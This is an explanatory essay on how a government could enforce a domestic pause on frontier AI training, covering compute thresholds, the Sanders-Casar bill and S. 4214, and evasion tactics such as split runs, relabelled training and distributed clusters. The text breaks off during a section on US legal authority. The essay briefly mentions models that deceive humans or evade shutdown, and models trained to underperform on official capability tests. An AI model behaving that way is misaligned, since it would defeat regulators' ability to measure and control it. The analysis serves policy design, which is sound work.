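# Enforcing an AI pause inside a country: companies, militaries, universities, startups and capital flight

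## What a government pause on AI would forbid

An AI pause is a legal order that stops a defined class of AI development until stated conditions hold. The idea entered wide public debate in 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop their largest projects for six months, and a bill proposing a pause reached the US Congress in September 2026. The United States has no such order in force, although some companies briefly halted work voluntarily during 2026. Much of the debate is about whether governments could agree on a pause with one another. Any government that decides to act must also enforce the order at home, against companies with large sums at stake, its own military, university laboratories, startups, and investors who can send their money elsewhere.

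### Training, inference and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there may be hundreds of billions or more. The parameters start out random. During a training run, the developer's software feeds the model text in small fragments (tokens), has it predict the next fragment, measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks and strengthen whatever led to success. These later stages also count as training because they change the parameters. Inference means running the finished model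 to get answers or actions, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

Both activities consume compute, a word that covers the calculations and, loosely, the hardware that performs them. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a training run they estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

with N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out the corrections. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and went through about 15.6 trillion tokens in training, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference needs only the two operations. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so Meta spent as much compute on training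 it as some 47 billion such answers would use.

The usual unit of hardware is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second. One H100 would need about 320 years to carry out 10^25 operations at its rated speed, and about 800 years at 40 per cent of that speed, which is typical in practice. At the same efficiency, about 3,250 chips would finish in ninety days, and 100,000 chips in three. Developers cannot easily spread those chips across distant sites, because the chips have to pool their corrections to the model after every training step, and the steps are only seconds apart. They usually build a cluster instead, with thousands of chips on one site, very fast links between them and as much electricity as a town uses. Inference is much easier to spread out, since a single machine or a small group of machines can serve each user. Most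 proposals for a pause therefore target training, because a large cluster has a fixed location and uses enough electricity to be noticed.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. It is appealing because a developer can calculate the figure before a training run begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold.

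### Pauses, bans and slowdowns

Unlike a pause, a ban has no end point. A slowdown leaves development legal but makes it take longer, for instance through compulsory tests or waiting periods. People in the debate use these words inconsistently. The 2023 open letter, which Sanders's staff quote in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), asked every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. The same summary quotes a later appeal, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual work, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely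 and strong public support for it. This is also a pause, because it would end once those conditions were met, though that may take decades or never happen.

A short pause is easier to enforce than an open-ended one. In a six-month pause, a company that complies keeps its staff and chips, and a rival that cheats gains half a year at most. In an open-ended pause, companies lose more by complying each quarter, while algorithmic progress makes violations steadily cheaper and easier to hide.

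Enforcing a pause at home also differs from verifying one between states. A government can license domestic companies, subpoena records, search premises, question staff under oath and send people to prison. It has none of those powers over a rival's laboratories, so it depends on whatever inspections the rival accepts and on what it can learn from satellites, spies and chip sales. Domestic enforcement still matters for verification, because a government that cannot account for its own training runs has little to show a foreign inspector. The two are also linked politically. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the September bill, acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That objection has force if foreign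 developers are close behind and would carry on, but much less if the danger comes from the domestic companies' own systems, as the bill's sponsors believe.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on 3 September 2026. The release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming". Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and each uses a different test.

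The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar defines artificial superintelligence by what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower. It covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. A fair number of people would say that the best models of 2026 already match humans across a broad range of tasks, but the later wording leaves more room to argue that these models fall outside the ban.

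A second capability test may matter sooner. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong outlet HK01, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It also reports that the ban covers owning or funding such systems, so it would apply to investors. The sponsors say in their press release that existing models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate AI research. If they are right, this part of the bill could cover products now on the market, and its scope would depend heavily on how a regulator measures "deceive".

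The bill would pause work on advanced AI systems, which it generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new federal department would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released. Existing chatbots could keep answering questions. Llama 3.1 was trained with nearly four times the threshold, and because Meta published its parameters, there are copies on computers all over the world. Read literally, the rule would cover some of the largest industrial projects in the country as well as a graduate student fine-tuning one of those copies, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, needs no large cluster and leaves almost no physical trace. It would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a fault.

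The pause would start immediately and end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Neither condition depends on the state of the technology. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it opened the following March, mostly by absorbing existing agencies. A department that had to recruit AI specialists and write technical rules from scratch would probably need longer. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by rushing the staffing and issuing minimal rules. Failing to nominate anyone would prolong it.

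A licensing system would follow the pause. According to Stan, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department could also order that a dangerous system be disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

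The bill would punish individuals as well as companies. Certain company decision-makers, and people acting independently of any company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they broke the law recklessly. Recklessness generally means that a person knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, which is easier to prove than an intention to break the law. Employees who do not make the decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years, HK01 reports. The sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which would lose the right to operate, be forcibly dissolved and have their assets seized. They compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties would also apply to attempts to circumvent the pause.

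The sponsors' summary and press release mention no exemption for the armed forces, universities or small companies. The ban applies to any "person or entity", but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* in 2019. Whether the bill would bind the Pentagon therefore depends on its definitions, especially on whether "entity" includes federal agencies.

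Neither version has become law. The Senate sent its bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House sent the other to Oversight and Government Reform. When the sponsors unveiled the bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gave it long odds in a Republican Congress. The report also noted endorsements from current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause to top the party's agenda "on day 1". Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after 3 January 2027, and the president can still veto it. In his September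 speech to the United Nations, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Donald Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a party-line vote would not be enough.

### Narrower and voluntary measures

Sanders had earlier introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 25 March. It would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. The bill also went to the Commerce Committee. Construction sites are hard to hide, so such a moratorium would be comparatively easy to police. But it would not restrict training in existing data centres, where the arithmetic above suggests a company with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^25 operations in about three days.

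Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would slow developers down without stopping them. It would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems above 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill, with fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A company that expects a new model to earn billions might treat such a fine as a cost of business, so it might be deterred less than by the threat of a prison term.

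The administration prefers voluntary commitments. Its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, The Standard reports. On 29 September, six days after Sanders introduced his bill, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page accord. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls during training and deployment, teams to check those controls, and outside evaluations. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", and the accord does not require any company to stop a training run.

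Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a proposal in November 2026 that falls between these positions. Under his legislative principles, a developer could finish a new model but would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successor. This would slow development by restricting inference, whereas the pause bills restrict training. If a company produced a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of AI research for three months in every four, though the company could keep using the previous model. To check compliance, an inspector would need the company's internal records of who used the model and for what. Power bills would not show this, because the same chips run the same model whether it is writing a customer's software or designing its successor.

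### The case for a pause and the case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the strictest position. He declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". He also wanted a limit on training compute that would fall over the years as algorithms improved. He would include militaries because he expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. Someone who thinks the risk is lower, or who mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI, doesn't have that reason to include militaries and would have to weigh the benefits and harms of exempting them.

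In a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers argue that a halt is enforceable because very few companies can make advanced AI chips and most of those chips sit in large data centres. Governments could register these clusters of chips, monitor how their owners use them and prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. Each signatory would have to do this on its own territory.

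Writing for the Brookings Institution in 2023, John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued against a moratorium and said it could not be enforced. Enforcement would be difficult because training is ordinary computation on chips that also do lawful work, and a developer that obeys falls behind one that continues in secret or abroad.

How much these two positions conflict depends on where the compute limit is set. A run of 10^25 FLOP over three months takes some 3,250 H100s, while a run at MIRI's limit takes about 325, which would fit in a modest machine room. A government would probably find clusters of 100,000 chips but is much less likely to find every cluster of 300. MIRI wants the lower limit because it expects algorithmic progress to make small runs dangerous, but that progress would also make enforcement harder. MIRI has the stronger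 argument if dangerous models continue to need enormous clusters; otherwise Villasenor does.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would get there nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He also expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in medicine, which a pause would delay. He runs Anthropic, which a pause would stop, so he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though his waiting period would bind the company too. His argument is mostly about other countries, and it does not show that a government willing to accept the competitive disadvantage would fail to stop the companies on its own soil.

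A government that paused AI would be asking large companies to give up the lead and future revenue that justify their spending on chips. It would be asking security agencies to forgo capabilities they fear a rival will get first, and universities to drop research they are used to conducting and publishing freely. Startups would have to survive on funding that may run out before the pause does, and investors would have to hold assets priced on the assumption that the next model will arrive on time.

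## Writing the rule: thresholds, definitions and avoidance

If a company wants to keep working through a pause, its lawyers will look for the order's trigger (the fact that brings a project under the order), and its engineers will plan projects that stay just short of it. Most of this is lawful, and drafters have to assume it will happen. Legislators and researchers have suggested four triggers: training compute, the hardware an organisation holds, what a finished model can do, and the time needed to get from permitted work to a dangerous model.

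### Four possible triggers

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to set thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the European threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a definite cut-off and the rest of the definition is vague. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute thresholds to tests for dangerous abilities because such tests find only the dangers that the testers thought of.

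A compute trigger covers the largest and most expensive runs and leaves nearly everybody else alone, but it misses capability gained in other ways. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, for a model that competed with the best of its time. An organisation can therefore comply by stopping just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and spending the money it saves on better data, more reinforcement learning or longer running times.

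A hardware trigger counts chips or megawatts, regardless of how the owner uses them. Biden's order also included one, for data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s. An earlier Senate bill used the same figure for "a set of physically co-located machines". Inspectors can count chips before anyone uses them, but the trigger covers sites that only run models for customers and misses developers that rent all their hardware. The words "physically co-located" leave another gap, because a company with 60,000 chips in each of two towns would exceed the limit in total without having a covered data centre.

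Measured capability comes closest to what people fear, and it's the basis of the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose. A rule based on it would cover a dangerous model even if it was trained cheaply. But a developer would already have broken the rule by the time tests showed it. A developer could also train a model to refuse the tasks on the official test, or to do them badly, while leaving the ability recoverable with cheap fine-tuning. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" in the summary by Sanders and Casar addresses this kind of avoidance. A developer might also decline to run the tests, so the rule needs to require testing, preferably by outsiders.

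The idea of counting time comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to make enough material for one weapon, up from two or three months. A year gave other governments time to notice and respond. The same reasoning gives a limit on chips:

n = C / (r × T)

Here C is the compute an organisation still needs to train a dangerous model, r is the working speed of one chip and T is the warning time the government wants. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and the government wants two years' warning. An H100 at 40 per cent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so no organisation may hold more than about 4,000 H100s. If an organisation already has a model trained with nine-tenths of the compute, C falls to 10^25 and the limit to about 400.

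Unlike the other triggers, this one takes account of the models, chips and methods an organisation already has. But nobody knows C. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, points out that researchers cannot even measure whether a given system is capable enough to produce a catastrophically dangerous successor on its own. A company told to stay two years away from danger could commission a forecast that put it five years away, and meanwhile accumulate code, data and half-trained models that shorten the time without adding chips. A prosecutor would struggle to disprove the forecast. Warning time seems more useful for choosing the numbers in a law than as a fact for a court to decide.

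A drafter would probably combine a compute threshold in the prohibition itself, a hardware limit that inspectors can check by counting equipment, and a capability test to cover models that fall below both.

### The site definition in S. 4214

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data centre by three conditions, all of which must be met. The buildings and equipment must stand on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected" ones. They must have the same owner or operator, or owners and operators under common control. Finally, the site must either serve "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale" or meet a hardware test. The hardware test requires a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, plus equipment that can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool components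 with liquid.

The thresholds suit new sites fairly well, since Nvidia's flagship systems since 2024 draw about 120 kilowatts a rack and need liquid cooling. They work less well for older equipment. An H100 takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 20 megawatts supports about 14,000 of them. A site just under that limit could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. A standard server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so an air-cooled site with one server per rack would not meet the rack and cooling tests, even with 100,000 chips.

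The bill would then cover that site only through the words "at scale", which it neither defines nor tells an agency to define. A vague phrase is a reasonable backup to a precise one, because a developer cannot design a building to fall just outside it. But it leaves honest builders unsure whether they may start construction until a judge decides. A drafter could keep the flexibility and remove most of the uncertainty by having an agency publish a figure for "at scale" and revise it.

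The common-control clause in the U.S. Senate text addresses an old way of avoiding a size threshold. Suppose a developer puts up three neighbouring buildings of 15 megawatts each and gives each one to a different subsidiary. If the law counted each owner's building separately, all three would fall below the 20-megawatt threshold. The clause instead treats them as one 45-megawatt data centre, whether the site has one occupant or several. But three 15-megawatt sites in different counties remain three sites even with a single owner, unless a court decides that a fibre-optic cable makes them "otherwise connected". The clause also does not clearly cover a developer that rents from three unrelated landlords, since a customer does not normally control its supplier.

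The bill also leaves "control" undefined. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring, which gave Microsoft a great deal of influence but was well short of a majority. A stricter clause would name a percentage and add other signs of control, such as board seats or an exclusive supply contract. The bill does require the Secretary of Energy to list, every quarter, all the financial vehicles involved in running each data centre, which would at least show officials who is behind a subsidiary.

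The bill halts "construction or upgrading". A company that replaced failed chips with newer, faster ones would call it repair, and could multiply a site's capacity that way over two or three years. Defining an upgrade as any work that raises the site's total operations per second would deal with this.

The bill as introduced has no penalty clause. The Secretary of Energy may issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections and condition future permits on compliance. The government could presumably also ask a court to order a builder to stop. But a company that needs one more site and no further permits has little to lose under the bill itself. The bill also lists no exemption for the military or for research. It prohibits construction rather than prohibiting a "person" from building, so it avoids the presumption that "person" excludes the federal government. A Pentagon or national-laboratory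 site that met the definition would therefore have a harder time arguing that the halt did not apply.

### Splitting a project between companies or stages

Common control matters just as much when the trigger is training compute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, then gives it to a subsidiary, which uses the same amount on reinforcement learning and passes it to a contractor for a third round of the same size. Training the finished model took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but all three projects would be lawful under a rule that counts each run or each company separately.

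Cumulative counting closes this gap by adding the compute of all the models a model descends from to its own total, whoever paid for it. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Caputo doubted that this phrase would cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, unless officials interpreted it quite broadly. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, supports a broad interpretation. It counts every activity meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A pause would need to count such activities after deployment as well.

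The rules for a pause should not copy the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company normally takes on the duties of the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares small firms that adapt a model for their customers. In a pause, however, three affiliates could each add 30 per cent in turn without crossing that threshold, and the model would end up with 2.2 times its original compute.

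Cumulative counting also fails if a developer trains several specialist models separately, each below the threshold, and sells them behind a single interface that sends each question to the right one. Caputo notes a related weakness in the AI Act, which refers to "models" when the risk may come from systems and agents. A drafter would have to add up the compute of all models that an organisation operates as one product. This might also cover a search engine that uses twenty small models, so the rule would probably need a floor below which a component does not count.

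American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who wanted to avoid the report learned to make several deposits of $9,000. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits for this purpose, even if the cash is legal. A pause law could likewise make it an offence to split a training run to stay under the threshold. Proving that purpose takes internal messages or a witness, so the offence would work best as a supplement to common-control and cumulative-counting rules, which need no proof of intent. A broad catch-all would be safer if enforced with stop orders or civil fines rather than prison sentences, because American courts strike down criminal laws too vague for ordinary people to follow.

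### Calling training something else

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. The model first produces many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the software then adjusts the parameters in favour of the attempts that went well. With the approximations used earlier, producing a token takes 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and training on it takes 6N. If a developer generates sixteen answers of equal length to each question and trains only on the best, it uses 32 units of compute for generation for every 6 it uses for training. A company that logged the generation as inference would report only 6 of those 38 units, or 16 per cent, as training.

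The remedy is to classify computation by how its output is used. If the output is used to change a model's parameters, the compute that produced it counts towards the threshold. An inspector then needs to know where the data went as well as what the chips were doing, and that is much harder to establish from outside. Barnett adds that the sharp distinction between training and inference depends on how AI is currently built, and later methods may blur it further. Running a model for longer on each problem already improves its performance without any training. If that alone could produce dangerous results, a pause on training would not prevent them, however carefully compute was counted, and the government would have to limit inference too.

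Companies could also label prohibited training as maintenance. They update released models all the time to correct faults, close security holes or add recent facts, and a government has good reasons to want some of those updates. It might allow modifications that use a small share of the original compute, but that share would have to be very small. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 mostly through reinforcement learning, which it said cost about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3. For about 5 per cent of V3's cost, it got a large improvement in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI judges that on some benchmarks the step to reasoning models was as big as the step to the Transformer, the design that underlies nearly all current language models.

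A maintenance allowance needs a cumulative limit for the whole pause, or a company will use the full amount again every month. It also needs a limit on capability gains. A regulator could require the developer to run the same tests before and after each update, and to withdraw any update that raised scores in listed areas such as cyberattack or AI research. Some safety repairs also make a model more capable, and those would need individual approval. The published summaries of the Sanders bill don't mention a maintenance allowance, and leaving one out would make the bill easier to enforce.

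### Models that never leave the building

Many safety laws apply when a product reaches the market. For AI that may be too late, because a developer can use a model for months before anybody outside knows it exists. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In a gap like that, staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. If a pause covered only releases, a company could develop several generations of models this way and release the latest on the day the pause ended.

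The AI Act has a version of this gap because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, a recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so each side in a dispute could cite the Act. S. 4214 has a similar gap. One condition for ending its moratorium is federal review of AI products "before those products are released", but a model kept in-house might never become a product.

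Barnett's further reason for applying the rule before training ends is that a finished model is easy to copy and can run on a handful of chips. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive, and training ordinarily leaves copies on many machines. Once the model exists, an enforcer has to look for files instead of an enormous cluster, and no one has found a way to prove that every copy is gone.

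A pause that takes this seriously prohibits the training and, separately, any use of a model trained in breach of the rule, including use by the developer's own staff. The Sanders bill partly does this. According to Tom's Guide, its ban on superintelligence covers developing and acquiring such systems as well as deploying and distributing them. Models finished shortly before the pause are a harder case, because the developer broke no law in making them and a ban on internal use would take away something it lawfully has. Amodei's proposed waiting period would partly address this, since it restricts only the model's use in AI research.

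### How fast a threshold erodes

Even a rule with no gaps in its wording gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a run at the cap C buys after t years what

C × g^t

would have bought at the start. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to C / g^t. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP and a pause of two years, that gives the following results, with 10 added as a middle value.

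| Efficiency gain per year | What 10^25 FLOP buys after two years, in compute at the start | Cap that holds capability constant | H100s that reach this cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 360 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 10^23 | about 32 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 | about 1 |

A government would want to know which row describes its situation. In the top row, inspectors look for machine rooms instead of giant data centres, which is difficult but familiar work. In the bottom row, they look for a single chip, and no compute threshold could be effective.

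The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, in models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates from different sources that agree with it, including a guess by Amodei. All three are roughly a factor of 3 or 4 per year.

The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, the analysis draws a line through the models that reached it with the least compute up to that point, to measure how quickly the requirement fell. The result depends on the averaging method. The median of those lines gives 16 times a year, while a weighted average, with weights the analyst chose by judgement,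 gives 60.

Such lines often rest on very few points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a similar method, fits a line wherever it has at least three models. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, describes the problems in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. Companies often keep their training compute secret. Benchmarks become too easy after a few years, which interrupts long-run comparisons, and developers sometimes train for the benchmark. Ho's earlier work assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that this assumption alone might have inflated some growth rates as much as ninefold. The published estimates, with their margins of error, run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

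The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's high figure of 60 is for catching up to a level that another model has already reached. Followers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. The figure is probably too high for a developer trying to surpass the best existing model while staying under the cap, because that developer has nobody to copy. It is more relevant where the best existing model is too dangerous to spread, because the cap then has to stop other developers from catching up.

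A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. Some algorithmic improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few such ideas, limiting the size of runs would remove part of it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the cap in the Sanders bill, so this effect is a reason for hope but too uncertain to plan around. Restrictions on research might slow progress further.

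With this much uncertainty, the procedure for revising the cap may matter more than the number in the statute. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it halves about every seven and a half months. If it falls by a factor of 60, it halves about every two months. Under the yearly revision in the Sanders bill, the requirement could therefore fall by a factor of 3 to 60 before the cap is adjusted. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be slower still. It lets the Energy Department propose a new definition but requires Congress to approve it, according to the bill summary on Congress Docket. The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, without putting the law through the full legislative process again, and Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a power of this kind. They also recommend that when a model reaches a known score on a broad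 set of tests with less compute than any before it, the regulator lower the cap to match. This approach uses capability tests to compare models, which they do tolerably well, and not to certify that a model is safe.

### Products designed to the limit

American export controls show how quickly an industry adapts to a published threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, which matched the processing speed of its restricted A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Both modified chips were lawful, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

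The department dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023, which brought both chips under control about eleven months after the A800 appeared. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, with about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed but more memory, which made it good at inference. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a chip was redesigned around a cut-off, she would control it the next day. But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, under the next administration, which announced a reversal three months later. For most of that time Nvidia was doing what the rule allowed, and the regulator needed about a year to respond to each new product. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, many delays of that length would undermine a pause.

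MIRI made a similar correction before its rule applied to anyone. Its 2025 draft treaty required registration of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits a second connected them, or if they worked together on a task over any network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the links inside a data centre and faster than almost any home connection, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (9 April 2026) describes a form of evasion that MIRI had underestimated. An evader could spread a training run over thousands of small groups of chips, each below the registration limit, and let them exchange model updates over the ordinary internet. The draft treaty already prohibited this, but officials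 who found one such group would see an unremarkable, unregistered machine room, and its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

The revised definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. That is the amount in 16 H100s. The H20, for example, is slow but has plenty of memory, so an evader could put 107 of them in one place and stay just under the old limit on computing capacity. Together they hold over 10,000 gigabytes, enough for a very large model. The memory limit allows only 13 at each site, so the evader has to use a smaller model or split it between sites, which is slower because the sites have to communicate over the internet.

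MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. That means tens of thousands of sites, each of which needs chips, power and visits from technicians. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Doubling the cost would stop a startup, but a company that already spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing might pay it. The greater risk for that company would be a technician revealing the run.

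## Legal authority, lawsuits and lobbying

A company can defeat a pause without breaking it. Its lawyers can argue that the government never had the power to order one, or keep the order in court until newer technology has made it outdated. Its lobbyists can get a pause bill changed before legislators vote on it. How well these tactics work depends heavily on which law the government relies on.

### Possible sources of power in the United States

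A new statute would be the safest legal basis for a pause. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power covers even cannabis that patients grow at home for their own use. A training run that depends on national markets for chips, electricity and engineers is a much easier case. The statute would have to be explicit because, under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a federal plan for moving power generation away from coal, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no federal agency can currently license or block general-purpose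 AI models. Scher works at MIRI, which wants a halt, so he had a strong incentive to find such a power if one existed.

A president acting without waiting for Congress would have to rely on a broad reading of an older law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it to make developers report large training runs, and nobody challenged that in court before Trump revoked the order. Mark and Scher think a generous reading might also let a president tell cloud companies to serve approved customers first and turn others away. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and a pause would cut them off, so the Act is a poor basis for a prohibition. It could plausibly support a duty to report, which an enforcer would want anyway.

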